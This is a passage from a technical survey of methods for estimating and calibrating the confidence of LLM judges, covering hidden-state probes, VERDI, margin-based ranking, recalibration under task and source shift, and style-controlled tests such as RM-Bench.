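Judging a case in both orders takes two calls. Simulated Annotators usually takes five, with longer prompts, and self-consistency often takes ten. A panel takes one call per model. Li and colleagues put GPT-6's fee at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, so for 1,000 cases, judging in both orders would cost about $24 and ten votes about $120. These calls can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow in proportion to their number, but a test that involves arguing with the judge has to wait for each reply.

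For pairwise tasks, averaging over both orders is usually the best first step, because it takes one extra call and directly tests for position bias, which is common. Single-response tasks have no order to swap, so the tester has to vary the rubric, the examples or the model. Further calls may add little. When Jung and colleagues increased the number of simulated annotators from one to five for GPT-4 on a set of real chat comparisons, the cost rose fivefold and agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.5%.

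## Training a separate estimate of whether the verdict is right

Repeated judgments can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. A tester with enough labelled verdicts can instead train a second, much smaller model to predict whether each verdict is right. That model can use the judge's internal activations, written analysis, or token probabilities under many different prompts as input.

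### A linear probe on the hidden state

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations for one token at one layer, which are together called the hidden state. Radharapu and colleagues took the hidden state h at the judge's last token, from a middle layer, and computed

confidence = w · h + b, cut off at 0 and 1

They chose the weights w and the constant b to minimize the Brier score on labelled verdicts. The judge doesn't change. Its prompt included an instruction to mention any doubts in its reasoning, so that the hidden state could reflect them.

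The training set had 4,000 verdicts from the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Half were on human preferences and half on questions with a known answer in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The eight judges were Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, the J1 versions of those three (fine-tuned for judging), Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. The baselines for the probe were stated confidence, self-consistency over ten runs, and a variant that also took the majority verdict of the ten.

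On other PPE questions with known answers, the probe had the lowest ECE for seven of the eight judges. For Llama 70B, the probe's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.208 for self-consistency. On human preferences, majority voting was slightly better for the two Qwen judges, but it takes ten runs per case instead of the probe's one.

The probe's results on two held-out benchmarks were mixed. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence and of the probe. The "constant" columns give a rough calculation of the ECE if the confidence were always the judge's average accuracy on the training mix.

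| Judge | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, probe | JudgeBench, constant | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, probe | RewardBench, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.21 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.190 | 0.24 |
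| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.03 | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.25 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.06 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 0.22 |
| Llama Scout | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.088 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.11 | 0.019 | 0.192 | 0.23 |

The probe beat stated confidence for every judge on JudgeBench, though only just for GPT-OSS, and lost to it for every judge on RewardBench.

### Is the probe cautious?

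Radharapu and colleagues explain the RewardBench result by saying that the probe is conservative. Because the benchmark is so easy, caution raises the ECE, while overconfidence hardly affects it. They add that caution is desirable where a wrong verdict has serious consequences, as in medicine or law.

The constant columns suggest instead that the probe's confidence stays too close to the judge's accuracy on the training data. Llama 8B was right on about 57% of the training mix and 74% of RewardBench. If its probe was underconfident throughout, the probe's average confidence on RewardBench was only about 0.60. The probe for Llama 70B adjusted much better. That model was right on about 66% of the training mix and 89% of RewardBench, where its probe's average confidence was about 0.82.

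The probe's low ECE on JudgeBench is little evidence that it recognized hard pairs. Accuracy there happens to be close to accuracy on the training mix, so the constant has a lower ECE than the probe for six of the eight judges.

Easy cases aren't a problem for the probe if they are familiar. Qwen 32B was right on 95.6% of the PPE maths questions, and the probe's ECE there was 0.032, slightly better than stated confidence. On RewardBench, the same judge was right on 93.8%, but the probe's ECE was 0.106. GPT-OSS fits the authors' account better, since its probe did worse than stated confidence even on the maths questions (ECE of 0.079 against 0.012). For the other judges, the probe's caution isn't a reliable safety margin, because a probe whose estimates stay near the accuracy in its training data will be overconfident on harder cases.

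The choice of loss also affected calibration. When the researchers replaced the Brier score with cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood), Llama 70B's ECE fell from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench but rose from 0.062 to 0.218 on JudgeBench. Both losses reward true probabilities, so a difference this large is surprising. The scoring may explain it. The paper describes using the probe's raw output, cut off at 0 and 1, as the confidence. A probe trained with cross-entropy normally outputs a logit, and cutting that off would turn every probability above 0.73 into 1. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which used probes to predict whether a model's own reasoning would reach the right answer, found about the same calibration with the Brier loss as with the standard one.

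The probe improved discrimination much less than calibration. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Llama 8B to 0.71 for Qwen 32B, and it beat stated confidence by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges compared. For GPT-OSS, the probe scored 0.62, below the 0.64 for stated confidence. Much of the probe's gain on JudgeBench therefore came from improving the overall level of confidence, which ordinary recalibration might also have done.

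### Probes for code and for position flips

Probes for judges of code also have trouble with new material. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b judge in one word whether a program was correct. No method they tested for predicting whether that verdict was right transferred reliably between a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical tasks that use software libraries.

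Moving between Python, C++ and Java worked better for Qwen3-Coder. The best method first finds the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict by copying activations from one case into another and checking whether the verdict changes to match. A probe on that part alone had an AUROC 0.09 higher than token-probability confidence after a change of language, and 0.04 higher than the best method that skipped this step. On gpt-oss, the probe had no consistent advantage.

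A probe can also predict whether a judge would change its verdict if the two responses swapped places. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained such probes on 534 JudgeBench pairs for four judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.85 on JudgeBench and, without retraining, between 0.69 and 0.85 on MT-Bench. Running the judge in both orders produces the training labels, so no correct answers are needed. But on the JudgeBench pairs that didn't flip, these judges were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

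### Checking the written analysis

VERDI, from Qi and colleagues, needs no access to the judge's internals. It is for judges that compare claims with a source document. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, check each one and then give a verdict, and a program computes three measures from the resulting text:

- **Step-verdict alignment** is the share of steps whose conclusion agrees with the final verdict.
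- **Claim-level margin** is the share of claims on the majority side, so 1 means that all the claims came out the same way.
- **Evidence grounding** is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, weighted by the length of each quotation.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a generated profile of a job applicant is accurate. This analysis is adapted from an example in the paper:

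1. Five years of Python: the résumé lists "Python 2019–2024". Verified.
2. Led a team of 12: the résumé mentions no team. Fabricated.
3. AWS certified: the résumé lists "AWS SAA-C03, 2023". Verified.

The verdict is "No", because one claim is false. Only the second step points to "No", so the alignment is 1/3. (Qi and colleagues give 2/3 for their version, which doesn't follow from their formula.) Two of the three claims had the same result, so the margin is 2/3. Both quotations are in the résumé, so the grounding is 1. The verdict is right despite the low alignment, since a single fabricated claim is enough for a "No".

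Suppose the judge had invented the quotation "managed a cross-functional team of 12", marked the second claim as verified and answered "Yes". Alignment and margin would both be 1. Only the grounding would indicate a problem. It would be 0.45, because just 5 of the 11 quoted words are in the résumé.

A logistic regression fitted on labelled verdicts combines the three measures with counts of words, hedging words such as "partially", negations and quotations. The table gives its AUROC.

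| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.681 | 0.699 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.654 | 0.648 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.637 | 0.560 | – |

GPT-5.4-mini returned no token probabilities to compare these figures with. For the other four judges, VERDI did better than token probabilities, which ranked verdicts about as well as chance or worse on these benchmarks. VERDI also did well on most of the private criteria for text about job applicants, with an AUROC of 0.915 on whether job details were accurate. It failed on whether the text overpromised, where its AUROC was 0.459, compared with 0.735 for stated confidence. Overpromising is mostly a matter of tone, so the judge has few separate claims to check.

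It isn't clear how much the three measures contribute. On the private data, the four counts alone had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.832 for the full model and 0.715 for the three measures without the counts. On FEVER, the full model did better than the counts alone (0.750 against 0.690). The results also depend on how the steps are read. On one criterion, alignment had an AUROC of 0.528 when a program searched for key phrases and 0.886 when a small language model classified each step, but on another criterion the key-phrase search did better.

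VERDI lost much of its discrimination when applied to another domain without refitting. A version fitted on the private data scored 0.855 there but 0.631 on FEVER and 0.517 on SummEval. The version fitted on FEVER transferred best, scoring 0.761 on the private data and 0.623 on SummEval, compared with 0.662 for a version fitted on SummEval itself.

Calibration was also worse where the judge was nearly always right. GPT-5.4-mini was right on 99.6% of the verdicts for one criterion, and VERDI's ECE was 0.115. Nearly all of that error must be underconfidence, not overconfidence as Qi and colleagues call it, because confidence can barely exceed an accuracy of 99.6%.

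### Learning to rank verdicts

The third method aims only at discrimination. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on Simulated Annotators, in which each prompt shows the judge a few of one person's preferences. With five annotators and five examples each, choosing one or more of a person's examples gives 31 possible prompts per person, or 155 in all. For each prompt, the judge gives the probability that the first response is better, and a small neural network turns the 155 probabilities into one confidence score.

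The network trains on pairs of verdicts, one that people agreed with and one that they didn't. A pair counts as an error unless

confidence in the agreed verdict ≥ confidence in the other + γ

where γ is the margin. If γ is 0.1, scores of 0.70 and 0.65 are in the right order but still count as an error, while 0.30 and 0.15 are fine. A wide margin makes it more likely that the order will hold on new cases, but it is harder to achieve when people's preferences are noisy. The training procedure therefore adjusts γ as it goes. In practice it also uses a smooth version of the error, so that the network can learn from small improvements.

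The method had the highest AUROC for every judge and dataset tested. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, it scored 0.667, compared with 0.580 for token probabilities and 0.582 for Simulated Annotators. The same network trained without a margin scored 0.618, so the margin accounts for more than half of the gain over Simulated Annotators. The best AUROC for any judge was 0.787, so many wrong verdicts still ranked above right ones.

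The better ranking didn't always give users the reliability they asked for. Jin and colleagues used the scores to set thresholds meant to keep agreement with people at 85% or more in at least 90% of repeated trials. With one sequence of three judges, agreement reached 85% in 94.8% of trials on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and safety. Simulated Annotators did worse on HH-RLHF, reaching 85% agreement in 46.9% of trials.

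These scores aren't probabilities, even though they run from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so lowering every score by 0.2 would leave the loss unchanged as long as none fell below 0. A user who wants calibrated confidence has to recalibrate the scores.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the judge | Labelled verdicts in the experiments | Judge runs per case |
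|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden states, so an open-weight model | 4,000 | 1 |
| VERDI | A written analysis that checks claims against a source | About 500 to 1,700 per task | 1 |
| Margin-based ranking | Token probabilities | About 3,000 per dataset, plus the annotators' examples | Up to 155 |

Of the three methods, only VERDI works with a commercial model that returns just text, but it can't handle pairwise comparisons. The probe is the cheapest to run, though a new version of the judge may need a new probe. Margin-based ranking is hard to justify on cost unless the judge is very cheap, and the paper doesn't test whether far fewer than 155 prompts would do nearly as well.

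All three depend on the accuracy of their labels. If the people who labelled the verdicts accepted the same wrong answers as the judge, the estimator learns to assign high confidence in those cases.

### When the reasoning supports the wrong answer

A wrong answer can be convincing enough that the judge's own reasoning supports it. None of these studies tests that case directly, so what each method would show is partly inference.

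VERDI would probably report high confidence, because all three measures equal 1 if every step wrongly concludes that a claim is supported and the quotations are genuine. Alignment was already at least 0.8 in 59% of its ordinary errors on FEVER, and Qi and colleagues say that no check of the finished text can detect such failures. Margin-based ranking would probably fail too if the answer misled the judge under most of the 155 prompts, because the network would receive the same one-sided probabilities as for an easy, correct verdict.

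A probe has a better chance, because the hidden state can contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts were right only 45.6% of the time, even when averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe trained on the same judges' hidden states to pick the better answer was right 84.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from learning that the shorter answer usually wins on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

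This shows that a judge misled by appearances may still have computed something that favours the better answer, but not that a judge unable to find the error may have done so. On JudgeBench, where the wrong answers contain subtle mistakes and length doesn't indicate which answer is right, the probe was no more accurate than the judge's verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers.

The LLMBar probe also trained on labelled examples of the same trick. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on seven of eight benchmarks and applied them without further adjustment to the one left out, the probes beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on normal runs of tool-using agents and tested them on runs in which an attacker interfered with the agent's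 instructions. For Qwen2.5-14B under one such attack, the probe detected wrong actions less well than token probabilities and self-consistency did. A probe for misled judges would probably need training examples of the kind of misleading answer it is meant to catch.

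## Moving a calibrated judge to new tasks and new sources of responses

Users recalibrate a judge with labelled verdicts from one set of cases, then apply it to others, such as a new task, harder questions or the answers of a newly released model. Trained probes lost much of their advantage on unseen benchmarks. Recalibration maps can also fail on new cases, though they might seem more likely to carry over because they contain only one or two fitted numbers. Without labels from the new cases, a user usually can't tell whether a map has failed.

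### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on the logit of a probability s:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The logit is 0 at s = 0.5, about 2.94 at 0.95 and −2.94 at 0.05. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a logit back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

On a two-way choice, this is the correction that Nandakishore applied to Laya: a T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Platt scaling has two numbers:

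g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

The slope a corresponds to 1/T. The intercept b shifts every logit by the same amount, so with a = 1 and b = −1, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.87 and 0.5 becomes 0.27. The tester chooses T, or a and b, to minimize the negative log-likelihood on labelled verdicts.

Calibration can work very well on data like that used to fit it. *WildReward* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to a reward model's score differences on half of a set of RM-Bench pairs and got an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 on the other half.

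Neither method changes the ranking of cases as long as the map is increasing. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it stays the same. A Platt map with a tiny slope and a large intercept could squeeze every score into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing the AUROC. A good AUROC on a new task shows that the scores still tend to rank right answers above wrong ones, but not whether a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of being right.

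Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking of answers by their probability of being correct, but it can still change a verdict. For example, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, it lowers a probability of 0.6 to 0.36, which changes the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect". Temperature scaling never changes the verdict on a two-way choice.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that if a new version of the judge ranks items differently from the old one, no single increasing map of its scores can restore the old order.

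### One judge, three temperatures

Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for JEV separately on three benchmarks and tested each temperature on held-out judgments from the same benchmark. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula above to a raw confidence of 0.95. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood on the held-out judgments, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Labels used | Temperature | 0.95 becomes | Loss before | Loss after |
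|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.80 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.66 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

A raw confidence of 0.95 becomes near-certainty under the temperature fitted on RewardBench but little better than a guess under the one fitted on HaluEval. Using either temperature on the other benchmark would give very different probabilities from those given by that benchmark's own temperature.

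Part of the spread is noise, though. The loss rose on RewardBench and JudgeBench even though Li and colleagues fitted and tested on the same benchmark. JEV was already well calibrated on those two, so there was almost no miscalibration to correct, and fitting to a few dozen labels could easily make it worse.

Much of the improvement on HaluEval probably comes from that benchmark's wrong labels. With the paper's probability floor of one in a million, a verdict given with a probability of exactly 1 adds 13.8 to the total loss if the labels count it as an error, so softening the probabilities quickly reduces the loss. On the answers with corrected labels, JEV was well calibrated without softening, and a temperature of 4.45 would have made it underconfident.

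### 1,176 moves from one task to another

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, directly tests transfer across eight tasks: maths word problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions, answers taken from a passage, two sets of yes-or-no questions, dialogue summaries, code, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 40 questions per task. Thirteen judges then scored the answers from 0 to 1: eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four newer ones with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

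Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs of an old task and a new one, so 13 judges give 728 moves. Repeating the moves for the main eight judges on answers from a second small model adds 448, for a total of 1,176.

Afrin and Shihab fixed the labelling rules in advance and used no human labels. Code had to pass unit tests, and the last number in a maths answer had to match the reference. The summary labels are weak because they came from word overlap with a reference summary, or from a small language model for the 65% of summaries that were borderline.

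The splits were small. The map was fitted on 24 answers from the old task. On the new task, 16 labeled answers were used to fit a competing local map, and the other 24 were used for testing. The table gives averages for the main 448 moves. The judges' raw scores had a Brier score of 0.414 and an ECE of 0.393. The harm rate is the share of moves in which the map had a worse Brier score on the new task than the raw scores.

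| Map | Labels used to fit it | Change in Brier score | ECE | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from the old task | −0.147 | 0.281 | 0.13 |
| Platt | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 0.371 | 0.34 |
| Temperature | 168 from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.271 | 0.17 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 0.254 | 0.09 |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 0.257 | 0.12 |

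The paper's main comparison is between a harm rate of 0.09, for temperature scaling fitted on 16 new labels, and 0.34, for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. These two results differ in both method and labels. With temperature scaling, new labels lower the harm rate only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. With Platt scaling, new labels lower it from 0.34 to 0.12. For someone with only old labels, switching from Platt scaling to temperature scaling lowers the rate from 0.34 to 0.13, a larger drop than new labels then add.

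Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its intercept reflects the old task's accuracy. Suppose 22 of the 24 answers from the old task were right and the judge's scores barely separated them from the other two. The best fit then has a slope near 0 and gives every answer about 0.92, which is far too high on a task where 40% of answers are right. About a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope below 0.01. Temperature scaling can't give every answer the same high score in this way, because it only moves scores towards or away from 0.5.

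#### How much the maps achieved

A low harm rate is easy to achieve when the raw scores are this poor. A judge that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of exactly 0.25, far better than the raw 0.414. The best map in the table gets about 0.243, so on average its probabilities were hardly better than a constant 0.5, and much of its benefit may have come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle. The small tests also inflate the ECE figures, since even a perfectly calibrated judge would get roughly 0.15 on 24 answers in four bins.

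The better judges show the value of new labels more clearly, because a calibration map from the old task can do more harm when a judge's raw scores are already reasonable. The four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling from the old task worsened it by 0.018 on average, with a harm rate of 0.55, while 16 new labels improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the old map worsened the score by 0.052, while the new labels improved it by 0.052 and did no harm in any of its 56 moves.

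Two features of the prompt may exaggerate the problem. The wording "how correct" invites a quality score rather than a probability. The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each response. The label for a maths answer depends on its last number, so the judge had to guess when that number was cut off.

Better probabilities didn't guarantee better decisions. Under a fixed rule that accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728.

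### Why accuracy and unlabelled cases aren't enough

The accuracy gap, which is the difference between the share of right answers on the old task and on the new one, is at best a weak predictor of how much Platt scaling will hurt after a move. Its correlation with the harm was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 on the second model's answers. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 new labels predicted the harm better for both models' answers, but a user who has those labels can fit a new map with them.

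A drop in accuracy on a new task is a poor guide to whether a judge is still calibrated. Suppose a calibrated judge gives half its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, so its accuracy is 0.75. On a new task, its accuracy drops to 0.65. If it now gives 0.9 to only a sixth of its verdicts and 0.6 to the rest, and is right on 90% and 60% of them respectively, it is still perfectly calibrated. But accuracy would also drop to 0.65 if the judge kept the half-and-half split and was right on 80% and 50%, and it would then be overconfident by 0.10 at both levels.

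These cases differ in the judge's average confidence, which a user can observe without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least the difference between accuracy and average confidence. So if a calibrated judge's accuracy drops and its average confidence doesn't drop by the same amount, the judge is no longer calibrated.

The reverse doesn't hold, and their construction shows how badly it can fail. A judge scores half the answers 1/4 and the other half 3/4. On the old task, 1/4 of the answers in the first group and 3/4 of those in the second are right, so the judge is calibrated. New task A is identical. On new task B, the judge gives the same scores in the same proportions, but 3/4 of the answers it scores 1/4 are right, and only 1/4 of those it scores 3/4 are. The accuracy and the average score are both 1/2 on all three tasks, yet the calibration error is 0 on task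 A and 1/2 on task B.

Their second negative result is that unlabelled data from a new task isn't enough to guarantee calibration on it. Suppose every case in the new task looks the same to the judge and gets the same score, and either 1/4 or 3/4 of the answers are right. A procedure that uses only old labels and unlabelled new cases has the same data in both situations, so it must output the same probability q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the first situation and |q − 3/4| in the second. The worst-case error is smallest at q = 1/2, where it is 1/4. More unlabelled data can't reduce it without an assumption about how correctness relates to what the judge sees.

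One such assumption is that similar cases have the same chance of being right on both tasks. The tester can then give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, a method called importance weighting. In a simulation built to satisfy the assumption, this improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. It changed nothing on the real tasks. A simple classifier could nearly always identify which task a question came from, so there were no similar old cases to weight.

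Afrin and Shihab also turned their lower bound into a formal test that rejects a borrowed map when the bound implies that its calibration error exceeds a tolerance. The test raised no false alarms, but it needs a very large number of labels to detect bad maps. With 16 labels it rejected nothing, and with 1,024 per task it rejected about 13% of the bad maps in a simulation.

### When the share of right answers changes

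Moving to a harder task changes how likely a verdict is to be correct, even if the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show this with Bayes' rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The figures below use their example judge, which accepts 90% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity).

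| Share of answers that are right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.43 |

When a judge is tested on an even mix of right and wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts might be right. A user who applied that figure to a task where 20% of answers are right would be overconfident by 32 points, even though the judge's error rates had not changed.

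If the two error rates really do stay fixed, the user can correct for this. The true share of right answers is

share right = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the last row of the table, the judge accepts 42% of the answers, so the formula estimates the share of right answers as (0.42 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.20. Bayes' rule then gives the new confidence of 0.43. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the share of right answers in the test data at 50% and varied it in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. The formula's estimate stayed unbiased, but three other corrections that assume the share is the same in both datasets did not.

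Error rates usually change when the task changes. Afrin and Shihab tried a related correction that estimates the new share from unlabelled scores. It helped in a simulation where only the share changed. On the real moves, however, its Brier score was 0.023 worse than that of the raw scores, and its harm rate of 0.49 was the highest of any method they tested.

### The same prompts with another model's answers

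A judge can also lose its calibration when the prompts stay the same but the answers change. If a developer replaces the model that writes the answers, or changes its instructions, the new answers differ in style, length and the errors they contain. Verdicts the judge gives with 0.8 confidence may have been right about 80% of the time on the old answers, but they may be right more or less often on the new ones.

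In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the two kinds of shift. They took a small reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
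| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the responses worsened both accuracy and calibration, while translating the prompts reduced accuracy only slightly and improved the ECE a little. LeVine and colleagues then randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in increasing amounts. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and the ECE was lower than on the original text.

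That last result offers limited reassurance, because when the summaries are nearly random words, there may be no better one to pick, and a model that reports about 0.5 is calibrated but useless. Mild shifts, where responses still resemble the training data, are riskier. Moving to a newer language model's answers to the same prompts is probably a mild shift. However, LeVine and colleagues tested only one reward model, and translation and scrambled words are crude stand-ins for a change of language model.

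#### What later studies measured

More recent work uses answers from real models, including some work on process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely the final answer is to be right. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that these estimates were consistently too high, and more so when a weaker model wrote the solution or the problems were harder. A weaker model is less likely to finish a promising start correctly, so the right estimate for a partial solution depends on which model continues it. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), a learned correction usually lowered the calibration error across six response models. The error fell especially sharply for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, on competition problems that were not used to train the correction.

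*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones when two models answer the same exam questions. It uses sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
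| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |

In biology, both judges were much worse on Gemma's answers, by more than chance can explain, and Mistral Large may have been no better than guessing on those answers. In maths, neither judge's difference was clearly above zero. Lee and colleagues' recommended correction assumes that such differences don't exist. When Fiedler applied error rates from one model's answers to both models' answers, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

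#### Testing whether a map still fits

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, call this problem a transport failure and propose a test for it. They had GPT-4.1-nano score responses to 4,961 real chat prompts and used GPT-5's scores as the truth. They fitted a map from the cheap scores to the expensive ones on responses from Llama 3.3 70B, then applied it to four other sources that answered the same prompts. For each source, the test computes

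average of (true quality − quality predicted by the map)

which should be 0 if the map still fits. These are quality scores and not confidences in a verdict, but the logic is the same for both.

Three sources passed: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with changed instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A fourth, instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers, failed, with the map overrating its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cheap judge had given these answers low scores, but not nearly low enough, though it still correctly ranked this source last. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, and the map overrated that code by 0.065.

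Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new source. A source can pass their test with an average error of 0 even if the judge overrates one group of answers and underrates another. Where that matters, they recommend checking each tenth of the score range separately. They also use another language model's judgments as the ground truth, so the test would miss any error that GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 both make.

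A calibration map can carry over reasonably well when the task is the same and labels are plentiful. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fitted Platt scaling for their company's judge on 1,024 maths answers from other models. They then froze it and applied it to 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training. The ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's token probabilities and was recalibrated in the same way. On problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly fails, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Lee and colleagues' calculation predicts this kind of overestimate when right answers become rarer.

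## Testing the judge on wrong answers that look right

A judge may encounter misleading answers by accident when it is used on a new task or a new source of answers, but a tester can also supply them on purpose. The tester takes pairs of a right and a wrong answer, rewrites the wrong one so that it looks better but is no more correct, and runs the judge on the original and rewritten pairs. Accuracy will probably fall on the rewritten pairs, and the tester checks whether the judge's confidence falls too.

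Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 plain pairs, and polishing the wrong answers makes it choose 15 more of them. Those 15 verdicts could go two ways:

- **Wrong and unsure.** The judge picks the polished answers with a confidence of about 0.6. A user who accepts only verdicts at 0.9 or above sets all 15 aside.
- **Wrong and sure.** The judge picks them with a confidence of 0.95. The threshold accepts all 15, and a stricter one helps only if the right verdicts have even higher confidence.

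A drop in average confidence doesn't show which of these happened, because it may come from verdicts that the judge still gets right. The tester also needs the AUROC and the error rate above the threshold for both the plain and the polished versions.

### The same answers in three styles

RM-Bench comes close to this design. GPT-4o wrote most of its answers. For chat prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and picked a right one and a wrong one using reference answers and unit tests. GPT-4o then removed the formatting from each answer to make a plain detailed version, and summarized that to make a concise one.

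Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, each written in three styles, which gives nine pairs. In three of the pairs, both answers have the same style. The right answer is more elaborate in three "easy" pairs, and the wrong answer is in three "hard" pairs. In 2024, a leading reward model scored 46.6% on the hard pairs, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The design keeps content only roughly constant. In the chat pairs, concise right answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong answers average 489, so the concise answer may leave out details that a judge could have used. Li and colleagues also warn that rewriting an answer can change its meaning.

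### Accuracy fell more than confidence

Li and colleagues ran JEV and GPT-6 on all nine pairs for each of 500 RM-Bench prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,000 judgments per judge. The table counts each order as a separate judgment.

| Judge | Measure | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | Accuracy | 89.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| JEV | Average confidence | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
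| JEV | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| GPT-6 | Accuracy | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-6 | Average confidence | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| GPT-6 | AUROC | 0.869 | 0.847 | 0.855 |

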